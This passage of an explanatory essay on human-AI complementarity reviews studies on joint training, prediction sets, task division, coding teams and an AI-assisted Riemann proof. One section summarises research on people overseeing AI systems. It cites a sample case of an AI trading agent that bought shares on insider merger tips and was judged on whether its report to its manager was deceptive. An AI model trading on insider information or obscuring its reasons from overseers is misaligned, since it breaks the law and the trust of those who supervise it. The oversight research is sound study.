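They tested this on galaxy photographs that volunteers had sorted into five classes, and on 127 lymph node slides that pathologists had checked for the spread of breast cancer. On the slides, over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the cases. A conventionally trained model misclassified 29% of that group. The jointly trained model misclassified none of it, but made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. The group contains only about 13 slides, so the improvement amounts to about four slides. The total loss, which includes a penalty for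 consulting a pathologist, fell by just 2%.

Joint training helped less when the model was more powerful. For one family of methods, it reduced the loss on the galaxy photographs by an average of 39% with the simplest models but only 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average reduction was 4.5% with the simplest models and close to zero with the largest. A simple model is bound to make many errors, so it matters a lot which ones it makes, while a model that can learn the whole task gains less from specialising.

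Prompting can also make a model less accurate alone but slightly more useful in combination with people. With the contrarian prompt that Byun and Wilder tried on social science experiments, GPT-5's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the best combination of its forecasts with people's fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. Prompts rarely had this effect, so Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should train language models to provide complementary information.

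### An experiment with two equally accurate AIs

Hemmer and colleagues used this kind of training to test whether people benefit from an AI that makes mistakes on different cases than they do. They used 1,200 photographs that earlier researchers had distorted with noise, in 16 categories such as dogs, cars and aeroplanes. They trained a baseline AI on the correct labels alone. They trained the complementary AI, which used the same network, on the correct labels and a person's answer for each image, to encourage it to learn the images that people find hard.

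The complementary AI performed worse on its own than the baseline. On the 240 test images, it made 81 mistakes (33.75%) and the baseline made 64 (26.66%). For the experiment, Hemmer and colleagues selected 15 of these images so that each AI got four wrong (26.66%), while taking into account which images only one of them got wrong.

The 144 participants classified each image, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. They saw only the AI's chosen category, not its confidence, because confidence scores from two separately trained models could have differed in ways that confused the comparison. Hemmer and colleagues also didn't tell them during the task which answers were right.

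| | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 68 |
| Person's error | 29.99% | 29.51% |
| AI's error | 26.66% | 26.66% |
| Team's error | 24.73% | 14.61% |
| Inherent potential (points) | 6.40 | 24.80 |
| Collaborative potential (points) | 20.26 | 1.86 |
| Inherent effect (points) | 3.68 | 21.96 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 58% | 89% |
| Collaborative effect (points) | −1.75 | −9.90 |
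| Total effect (points) | 1.93 | 12.06 |

Both groups did significantly better than the AI alone, but the gain was about six times as large with the complementary AI. Since the two AIs were equally accurate on these images, and people in the two groups were about equally accurate alone, the difference must come from which images each AI got wrong. This is strong evidence that members' individual accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will do as a team.

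Multiplying the published shares by the number of answers recovers the counts behind them:

| Independent answers | Baseline AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 725 | 466 |
| Only the AI right | 111 | 282 |
| Only the person right | 73 | 253 |
| Neither right | 231 | 19 |
| Total | 1,140 | 1,020 |

People were right in 24% of the cases that the baseline AI got wrong and in 93% of those that the complementary AI got wrong. If people's and the AI's errors had been independent, both figures would have been about 70%, and the inherent potential would have been about 19 points. The baseline AI therefore shared far more errors with people than expected by chance (kappa of 0.60), while the complementary AI shared fewer (kappa of −0.30). Part of the contrast arose because the baseline AI complemented people unusually poorly on these 15 images.

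The selection also removed the drawback of the training, since the complementary AI's 17 extra mistakes on the full test set did not affect the experiment. The results show what people can do with an AI whose errors differ from theirs, but not how much a developer would gain overall by training one. Because each AI gave every participant the same answers, all the inherent potential in each group comes from only four images.

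Hemmer and colleagues conclude that a larger capability asymmetry can help teams capture more of the inherent potential, because the share realised rose from 58% to 89%. A simpler possible explanation is that people in both groups kept an answer when they felt certain, and that those working with the complementary AI were no better at judging it. Nearly everyone recognised the four images that the complementary AI got wrong, so they may have been sure of their answers and kept them. The few who recognised the images that the baseline AI got wrong may well have been less sure, and they accepted the AI's answer more often.

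### Why the collaborative effect fell

The collaborative effect (new correct answers minus lost ones) was −20 with the baseline AI and −101 with the complementary AI. As calculated earlier, the group with the complementary AI lost at most 43% of the answers that only the AI had right. If it kept every answer that both the human and the AI had right, it lost at least 36%.

It is less clear whether the complementary group rejected good advice more often than the baseline group did. If the baseline teams found no new correct answers, they lost the correct answer in 20 (18%) of the 111 cases in which only the AI was right. At that rate, the complementary group would have lost about 51 correct answers. Its larger number of such cases would then explain only about 40% of the fall in the collaborative effect, and a greater tendency to reject the AI's advice would explain the rest.

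But the baseline group had 231 chances to find new correct answers. If they found between 20 and 27, they must have lost between 40 and 47 of the AI's correct ones, which is the same 36% to 43% as in the complementary group. A success rate of about one in ten on the images that both sides got wrong would therefore explain the whole fall, without any change in how people treated the AI. The published averages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because they give only the difference between answers gained and answers lost.

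In their preprint, Hemmer and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the complementary AI less after seeing it fail on images they found easy. It should be possible to test this with their data, because each participant saw the images in random order. If the suggestion is right, people should have rejected more of the AI's correct answers after an obvious mistake than before it. Such a loss of trust would be a drawback of training for complementary errors, because this training makes it easy for people to notice the AI's mistakes but not the value of its correct answers.

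### A test to separate capability from information

Hemmer and colleagues define the two sources of complementarity clearly, but they classify past cases in two ways. In one passage, they describe the large variety of cases in an AI's training set as information that only the AI can access. In another, they count the cases a model has seen in training, and the experience people gain over a lifetime, as part of capability.

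One way to tell a difference in capability from a difference in information is to give the party that erred the input it lacked, in a form it can use, and have it answer again. If the gap between the parties closes, they differed in information. If the gap remains, they differed in capability, and if it partly closes, they differed in both. Only facts that the party couldn't have worked out from what it already had should count as missing input. Otherwise, the correct answer itself would count, and giving it to the party would make every difference look like one of information.

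The house-price experiment came close to running this test on people, whose errors were 20% smaller when they also had a photograph. The photograph gave people information they had been missing, but it would not have helped the AI, which could not read images. The AI lacked the capability as well as the information, so only a different model could have overcome its disadvantage.

A particular past case is best treated as information, and what a party has learned from thousands of cases as capability. For example, a doctor remembers a patient from twelve years ago and so recognises a rare disease that an AI misses. If the AI makes the right diagnosis after reading the notes on that earlier patient, it lacked information. If those notes were already in its training data, it lacked the capability to connect them to the new patient. The same distinction applies when the AI has the experience.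 A radiologist could not study 100,000 old scans in time, but might solve the case after seeing the one that resembles it most. Somebody would first have to find that scan, though, and finding it is part of the AI's capability.

If a doctor and an AI calculate a dose from the same ten numbers and the doctor makes a mistake in the seventh step, the difference between them is one of capability, because the doctor had all the necessary information. This is true even if a calculator or another ten minutes would remove the difference. The lymph node slides that Wilder and colleagues used are a real example. Pathologists working under time pressure made errors on them, which were judged against the diagnosis of an expert who had looked at the same slides with unlimited time.

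Whether a gain comes from a difference in capability or in information affects what a team should do. A doctor can tell an AI about a patient's symptoms in a sentence but can't pass on years of practice that way. The source of a gain also affects how long it is likely to last, because a better model may match a person's skill but still won't have information about a symptom that nobody recorded.

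### What is left when the AI improves

Hemmer and colleagues' AIs were wrong on about a quarter of the images. A team whose AI had an error rate of 3% would have at most 3 percentage points of inherent potential, however different the AI's errors were from people's. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the cases that only the AI gets right grow to include everything that people get wrong, and the asymmetry becomes one-sided.

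On some tasks, people can still be right where recent models are wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an answer is factual or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. People's errors were also less correlated with those of the models (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were with each other (0.60), so a person could add something that a second AI would not.

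These figures don't represent tasks in general, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that models find hard. They reviewed more than forty sets of questions, required a screening model to score below 70%, and often excluded a set because models already had close to a perfect score. The 12.7% is also likely to shrink as models improve. It is Sonnet's 34.7% error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that people got right, 37%. If a later model erred on 10% of the questions and people could still correct 37% of its errors, the inherent potential would be 3.7 points. It would be smaller if developers first fixed the errors that people find easy to spot, and larger if the remaining errors were mostly odd lapses anyone would notice.

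People who count shared evidence twice face a further limit. For them, the error formula from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the range of AI capability in which the team beats both members, again with a precision of 1 for both the person's evidence and what was known beforehand:

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Precision of the AI's evidence at which the team beats both |
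|---|---|
| 25% | Below 2.6 |
| 50% | Below 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 75% | None |

With an overlap of 50%, an AI whose evidence is 1.5 times as precise as the person's would do better alone. Someone who allowed for the overlap would not face this limit, though the gain would shrink as the AI improved.

People may also correct a strong AI less often. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and see signs of it in their seven clinical studies, but comparing different studies can't establish that improving an AI causes people to correct it less.

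The capabilities of both people and AI can change as people gain experience and developers update models. Hemmer and colleagues therefore suggest using their measures to monitor whether a team's members remain complementary. To do this, a hospital would have to keep asking its doctors to diagnose at least a sample of patients before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and repeat the comparison after each update.

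## How interaction can yield a correct answer neither side had

When a person and an AI are both wrong, interacting can lead them to the right answer only if one gives the other something it can use to form a new answer. Holding different evidence can be enough, as with the patient for whom each side held 6 points. Even without new facts, one can suggest a list of candidates, find a flaw in the other's reasoning, take over a step, or give the other a reason to think again.

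### Shortlists

Suppose a person mistakes a bus in a badly distorted photograph for a boat. An AI assigns a probability of 50% to truck, 25% to car and 15% to bus. If the AI reports only "truck", the person has two wrong answers to choose from. If it instead asks the person to choose between truck, car and bus, the person has to give up "boat" and may notice the row of windows and pick "bus".

Researchers call such a list a prediction set. They usually build it with conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers. If the AI gave the correct category a probability of at least 12% on 95% of past photographs, a list of every category with at least 12% will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. The list for the bus has three entries. Raising the 95% target would make the lists longer and choosing from them harder.

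Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested lists of possible answers on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about distorted photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. People did better with shorter lists if the right answer was on them, except when the photographs were very easy.

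In one version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list. In another, they could also pick "Other" and name a different category. People were more accurate in the strict version at every useful list length, even though they could not be right when the list omitted the correct answer. In the freer version, there were fewer cases where people found a correct answer missing from the list than cases where they missed one that was on it.

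The people working alone could also see all 16 categories, so the lists must have helped by removing tempting wrong answers, not by reminding anyone of a forgotten category. In medicine, a list might also help with recall, because a nurse may recognise the name of a rare skin disease but be unable to recall it unaided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, mention a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. In a study of the tool, doctors and nurses improved their diagnosis in 1 of every 8 to 10 cases. Some of those improvements may have come from adopting the AI's first choice, which would be selection.

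*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three candidates that shows how much removing a tempting answer can help. If the candidates are diseases A, B and C, and 100 patients look identical to an AI, the AI's best answer is A for all of them, because A is the most common. A doctor who examines the patients can only guess when the disease is A. The doctor recognises B and C 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes them for A, never for each other.

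| True disease | Patients | AI alone right | Doctor alone right | Doctor right when choosing between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 13.3 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 21 | 35 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 49.3 | 60 |

The best list contains only B and C. It leaves out A, the AI's first choice, because A is also the doctor's usual mistake. Of the 60 correct diagnoses, 24 are new, because the doctor and the AI had both said A when the disease was B or C. By Hemmer and colleagues' formulas, the whole gain is collaborative, with an inherent effect of zero and a collaborative effect of 24 − 13.3 = 10.7.

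However, all 40 patients with disease A get a wrong diagnosis, including 13 whom the doctor and the AI would both have diagnosed correctly. Always choosing the better of the two independent answers would have given 76 patients a correct diagnosis. Using a list can therefore produce many new correct answers and still be far less accurate than choosing well between the independent answers.

Conformal prediction could not have produced this list, because it adds candidates in the order of the AI's probabilities and so always starts with A. The best it can do here is to list all three diseases, which is no help at all. De Toni and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that also takes into account which answers people tend to confuse. They tested it on the photographs with simulated people, whose mistakes followed the pattern of real people's:

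| Distortion | People alone | AI alone | With conformal lists | With De Toni and colleagues' lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second strongest | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Strongest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The simulated teams beat both members, but the procedure used exact knowledge of how the simulated people would choose, so real people would probably gain less. The scores also don't prove that the teams reached correct answers neither member had. If the members' errors were independent, at least one member would be right about 92% of the time at the strongest distortion, which is higher than any accuracy achieved with the lists.

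Straitouri and colleagues use the term counterfactual harm for cases that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the list. If a shorter list that still contains the right answer never makes people worse, the rate of harm is the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the list omits the right answer, so it can be estimated before anyone uses the system. On the photographs, every setting that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings caused harm in more than 1 case in 100. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) has the person and the AI build the list together under a rule meant to limit such harm. The joint lists were better than either party's own, but people still have to pick the right item from the list and sometimes miss it.

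The right answer counts as new here even though it was on the AI's list, because only the AI's first choice counts as its independent answer. But the AI had some evidence for the right answer, and if the person had also given probabilities, a fixed rule might have found that answer without any interaction, as averaging did for the benign tumour.

### Criticism

A critic can spot an error without knowing the right answer. Suppose a nurse and an AI each calculate a child's daily dose of a medicine. The prescription is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight four times a day, and the child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kg, so the correct total is 1,200 mg. The AI mistakes the 44 pounds for 44 kg and gets 2,640 mg. The nurse converts the weight correctly but counts three doses a day and gets 900 mg. When the AI shows its working, the nurse objects that the child is too small to weigh 44 kg. The AI corrects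 the weight, keeps its four doses and arrives at 1,200 mg.

The nurse objected to only one step, which was enough to correct the answer because the rest of the AI's calculation was sound. If both had misread the weight, neither would have objected. If the nurse had also persuaded the AI to change four doses to three, the team would have reached the nurse's own wrong answer. If the AI had reported only "2,640 mg", the nurse would have known that they disagreed but not which step to check.

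Mistaken objections are a bigger problem when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a critic objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The critic then makes 8 justified objections and 9 mistaken ones. If the AI changes its answer after every objection, it loses 9 correct answers and gains at most 8.

Finding the flaw can also be much easier than repairing it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts an example involving only people. In June 1993, the mathematician Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap but didn't show how to repair it. Wiles spent a year trying to close the gap, first alone and then with a former student, Richard Taylor. The solution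 was an approach that Wiles had discarded earlier.

AI has sped up the first half of this process, finding the problems. In November 2026, a mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Reports like these lead to a correct answer that neither side had only if somebody can fix the problems.

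### Division into steps

A person and an AI can both fail at a task because each gets stuck at a different point. Suppose a programming task has two steps, working out what the customer wants and writing the code. The person has a 90% chance of getting the requirements right but only a 20% chance of finishing the code in time. The AI's chances are 10% and 95%. If the steps are independent, the person working alone completes 18% of tasks and the AI working alone completes 9.5%. If the person works out the requirements and the AI writes the code, they complete 85.5%.

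The team solves far more tasks than it would by choosing between two finished attempts, one from the person and one from the AI. If the two fail independently, at least one of them succeeds on about 26% of tasks, so most of the team's successes must be on tasks that neither would have solved alone.

A gain from dividing a task between a person and an AI is collaborative if an instance is the whole task, but not if it is a single step. At each step, the team is only selecting the party that is better at it. A company that recorded each party's success at each step could find the whole gain in their independent results, with no discussion needed beyond handing over the requirements. The same is true of a scan that one party reads and another interprets, so an experimenter has to decide whether an instance is a task or a step before calculating the inherent and collaborative gains.

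The more steps a task has, the more likely it is that one will fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 60% of attempts. An early mistake can also waste later work, as when an error in the requirements makes good code useless. Whichever side takes over also needs to understand what it receives. If the person leaves an ambiguity in the requirements, the AI may resolve it wrongly, and neither will notice until the code fails.

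Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed the coding tasks in *CentaurEval* to be hard for people alone and for AI alone. They made basic programming problems hard for AI models by adding vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and business rules. To make the tasks hard for people, they added tedious work and unfamiliar algorithms and set a limit of 60 minutes per task. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and every other leading model tested solved at most 10%.

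The 45 participants were computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used AI for coding. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in this study. For each problem, some participants worked alone and others used Copilot. The AI also attempted 450 tasks without the participants, once with no human input and once with a researcher who fixed procedural failures but did not help with the reasoning.

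| Difficulty | People alone | AI alone | AI with procedural help | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
| All | 18.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 31.1% |

People solved 17 of 90 tasks (18.9%) alone and 28 of 90 (31.1%) with the AI. If teams solved only tasks that the person or the AI would have solved alone, their success rate would be at most the sum of the two separate rates, which is 19.6%, or 21.8% if the AI gets procedural help. The higher team rate suggests that they solved at least some tasks that neither would have solved alone. Repeated attempts by the AI don't explain the difference. With ten attempts per task and procedural help, it solved 4.2%, which would raise the limit to only 23.1%.

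The evidence is not conclusive, because the samples were small. The 95% confidence intervals are 12.1% to 28.2% for people alone and 22.5% to 41.3% for the teams. A test comparing each participant's results in the two conditions found that the teams did significantly better than people alone (p = 0.007), but it did not check whether they beat the 19.6% limit. Nobody did the same task both alone and with the AI, so the data also can't show which particular correct answers were new.

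Some participants may have known how to solve a task but lacked the time to finish it within the hour. By typing faster, the AI would still have helped them reach a new correct answer, but an extra hour might have done the same. The participants' own reports suggest that the AI did more than save time. About half said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach it proposed, and 80% said they had used it to brainstorm about strategy.

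Luo and colleagues tested the models that Copilot's agent mode supported in July 2025, and models have become much better at coding since then. They acknowledge that whether a task requires collaboration depends on the model. If a newer model could solve half of these tasks alone, a team that solved 31% would do worse than the AI. The experiment therefore supports the claim that dividing a task can produce new solutions more strongly than the claim that these tasks still need a person.

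### A prompted second look

When a person makes a slip on a problem they can solve, an AI that disagrees can prompt them to check their work, even if the AI's answer is also wrong. Suppose a person adds up a bill correctly but swaps two digits and writes $412 instead of $421. An AI misreads one item and gets $398. The person sees that the totals differ, adds the numbers again and finds the swapped digits.

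Disagreement between a person and an AI helps show which answers to recheck, because it is more common when the person is wrong. Suppose both answer 100 questions with four options each, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, with wrong answers spread evenly. They disagree on 48 questions, and the person is wrong on 27 of these. If rechecking corrects a third of the person's wrong answers and changes a tenth of the right ones to wrong ones, then rechecking only the disagreements raises the person's score from 70 to about 77, compared with 73 for rechecking all 100, and takes about half as many checks.

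Only 2 of the 9 repaired answers are new, though. On the other 7, the AI was already right, so the second look only led the person to adopt its answer. The method also misses the 3 questions on which both give the same wrong answer. It fails altogether when people respond to disagreement by giving up good answers too readily or by defending their first answer instead of checking it.

An explanation can help more than a bare disagreement because it can show the person which part needs checking. If a person and an AI both get the total of a bill wrong and the AI lists the items it counted, the person can see which one it misread and find their own mistake while comparing that list with theirs. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may instead lead the person to accept that answer.

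A person can prompt an AI in the same way. Anthropic described a case from August 2026 in which its model Claude was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After the first 650 ideas failed, an employee who was not a mathematician asked it to try again, offering little more than encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new related bound, which two of the company's mathematicians examined.

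The person contributed no mathematics, so the new bound came from Claude's own ability. It still counts as a new correct answer, but an automatic message saying "try again" might have worked just as well. An experimenter would have to compare the person's prompts with automatic retries to find out whether the prompts did more than allow another attempt. More attempts are not always enough. In the coding experiment, Copilot working alone retried automatically up to 25 times and still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

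### Work with no independent answers

The coding experiment could at least compare teams against people alone and AI alone on similar tasks. Most essays, business plans and research projects have no such comparison, because the person and the AI work together from the start. People may also disagree about how good the result is, which leaves no agreed loss to put into the formulas.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a useful case because it has only the first of these problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that full checks, including one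 with a second, independently written program, found no errors. The team's loss is therefore as clearly zero as it could be.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge had them work on combining two very different ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then began to take the lead and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion for how long a certain chain of constructions should be, and says there were tens of such moments.

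This resembles a division into steps, with Alpöge choosing the direction and Claude doing much of the rest. But knowing who contributed what doesn't tell us what each would have achieved alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That may be right, but Marcus has no run of Claude alone, with the same time and computing power, to support it. There is also some evidence against it. Torres, summarising a report in *Quanta Magazine*, notes that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most from a single prompt. But those were different problems, so they don't settle what Claude could have done with this one.

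Claude's failed attempt in August isn't a fair measure of the AI alone, because a person was also involved and it took place before October 6, when OpenAI announced the result that begins Alpöge's timeline of the proof. Masullo's draft comes closest to showing what a person can do without AI. But it doesn't show what Alpöge could have done alone, because it was unfinished and Masullo is a different mathematician with different ideas.

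If Alpöge and Claude would both have failed alone, the formulas assign the entire gain to collaboration, but if Claude would have succeeded alone, there was no gain. The record of their conversation is consistent with both possibilities.

The gain could not be inherent in either case. With only one instance, the better member does at least as well as the other, so the inherent potential is always zero. Inherent gain would be a meaningful category only if the proof were one of many problems that Alpöge and Claude had each worked on alone, and then the result would depend on the choice of other problems.

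Experiments could still show whether a particular contribution mattered. Researchers could vary how much of Alpöge's guidance they give to copies of the same model that have no access to the finished proof. For example, some copies could get only the problem statement, while others also get the idea of combining the two methods. If 6 of 10 copies found a proof with the idea and none did without it, the idea was clearly important. Researchers couldn't run the reverse experiment on Alpöge, who can't forget what Claude contributed. If the proof needed both the idea and Claude's work, removing either would remove the whole gain, so the experiments would give no basis for any particular split between them.

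## How advice can remove the differences a team depends on

Hemmer and colleagues calculate the inherent potential from independent answers. Many workplaces never collect these, because workers see the AI's answer from the start.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 claims. A fact-checker working alone is right about 60 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 70. When shown the AI's verdicts, the same fact-checker is right about 74 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, for a total of 78. The fact-checker's accuracy has risen by 8 points, but the fact-checker now catches only 4 of the AI's errors instead of 10. Best-of-both accuracy, the share of claims that at least one of them gets right, has therefore fallen from 90% to 84%.

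People can correct fewer of an AI's errors even when they don't simply copy it. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but also gave the predictions too little weight. Someone who does both uses less of their own knowledge without getting the full benefit of the AI's. Social pressure may add to this. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson gave 1,445 crowd-workers straightforward images to classify, and many followed the AI's recommendation when it was wrong. They suggest that people conform to an algorithm partly because their workplace treats it as legitimate.

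### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues looked for this effect on their 3,957 questions about overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters under three conditions: without help, with a shortlist of answers, and with the task divided into subtasks. Each question received three answers in each condition, and they used the most common one.

They call the share of questions on which only the people are right the opportunity, and the share on which only the AI is right the risk. For people without help and Sonnet, these are 12.7% and 15.5%. Both sides were right on another 49.8%, which gives:

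- people's accuracy = both right + opportunity = 62.5%
- AI's accuracy = both right + risk = 65.3%
- best-of-both accuracy = both right + opportunity + risk = 78.0%

A team that always chose the right answer when either side had it would therefore beat the AI by the opportunity and the people by the risk. The available gain is measured against the better member, so it is the smaller of the two shares, here 12.7 points. This is the same quantity as the inherent potential. If the people were right on every question, the opportunity would be 34.7%, but the risk would be zero and the team would have nothing to gain from the AI.

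The corrections that people could offer were often refusals of unsafe tasks. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people would have accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right and people were wrong 15 times, and the reverse happened once.

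### Fewer corrections with help

For the shortlists, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each. Shi and colleagues showed raters the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, hoping to discourage them from just taking its top answer. For the subtasks, Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers.

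The table compares each kind of help with the model that supplied it. The opportunity, risk and best-of-both figures for people with help can be calculated from the published rates.

| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet, shortlists | Gemini, no help | Gemini, subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
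| Where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Best-of-both accuracy | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With subtasks, people became 2 points more accurate and overtook Gemini, which was right on 63.4% of the questions. Best-of-both accuracy, however, fell by about 5 points. Because people were now more accurate than Gemini, the risk became the smaller share, and the available gain fell from 13.2 points to 6.9.

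Hiding the ranking did not stop raters from choosing the answer Sonnet ranked first. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both sets of questions have two possible answers, so choosing at random would have been right half the time. Raters may have found the same wrong answers tempting anyway, or Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them. The shortlists that helped people recognise distorted photographs gave only category names, without reasons.

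In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips about a merger and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three raters without help agreed. The three raters who saw the shortlist all called the report deceptive. The shortlist included Sonnet's argument that the report obscured the real basis for the trade. Two of these raters were 50% confident and one was 25% confident, so they seem to have accepted the argument despite their doubts.

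The subtasks should have directed raters to the parts where Gemini was uncertain. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

Help sometimes led raters to errors that the model didn't make alone. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after two other people's. Gemini found the right name alone, and so did one of the three raters who had no help. The three raters with subtasks each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

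### Whether the help caused the losses

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, with different people in each condition for a given set of questions, and there is no record that people were assigned at random. For the robot questions, all the ratings made without help came from only 11 people, while those made with subtasks came from 43.

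If the raters without help had simply been more careful, they should have done better whether or not the model was right. Instead, their accuracy was higher than with either kind of help where the model was wrong, and lower where it was right. Greater care can't easily explain that, but greater caution might on some questions. On the robot questions, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with shortlists and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans was higher with help. Cautious raters, who refuse more readily, would produce the same pattern, and with only 11 people, a few such raters could affect the results.

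Two mistakes had also distorted the comparison before Shi and colleagues found and corrected them. On one set of factual questions, old data had given the condition without help about seven ratings per question instead of three, and a vote among seven people tends to be more accurate than a vote among three. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because of how they were typed, but almost none from people with subtasks.

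The factual questions also pose a problem, because the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. Accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points with shortlists. Without these questions, people's overall accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points instead of falling by 0.8. The overall decline is therefore weak evidence about shortlists in general.

### Choosing between the answers afterwards

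A team could still benefit from the remaining corrections if it knew when to use them. Shi and colleagues tested routing rules that chose between the people's answer and the model's, mostly by confidence. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions in each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone.

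Some rules did slightly better when Shi and colleagues pooled all the test questions. When people answered without help, always taking the answer from whichever was more confident, the person or the model, gained 0.9 points over either model alone. The available gains were about 12 points with Sonnet and 13 with Gemini.

The rules relied on signals that only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the three raters would identify the right one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One trained rule always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Another rule compared how consistent each side's answers were and favoured the model in a tie. It missed 39 corrections to Sonnet on unsafe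 robot tasks because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

Routing also did not restore the accuracy that people had lost through help. On questions that the model got wrong, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had seen shortlists than with raters who had no help. With subtasks, the difference was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance.

### Several people with the same adviser

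Losing differences matters more when a team includes several people. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If advice makes each of them right 80% of the time but they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, use "unique human knowledge" to mean what people know that an AI does not. In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. They concluded from simulations using the data that groups of people with AI advice are far less effective than groups without it.

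*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, describes the experiment in more detail. Each participant sorted 100 images into ten categories. Of the participants, 146 worked alone and 160 received recommendations from an AI that was right on 77 images. A single person with advice was about 12 points more accurate than one without and about 3 points more accurate than the AI, so advice had produced complementary team performance by the usual test.

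They also fitted straight lines relating accuracy to how certain the AI was about an image. The lines give these approximate results:

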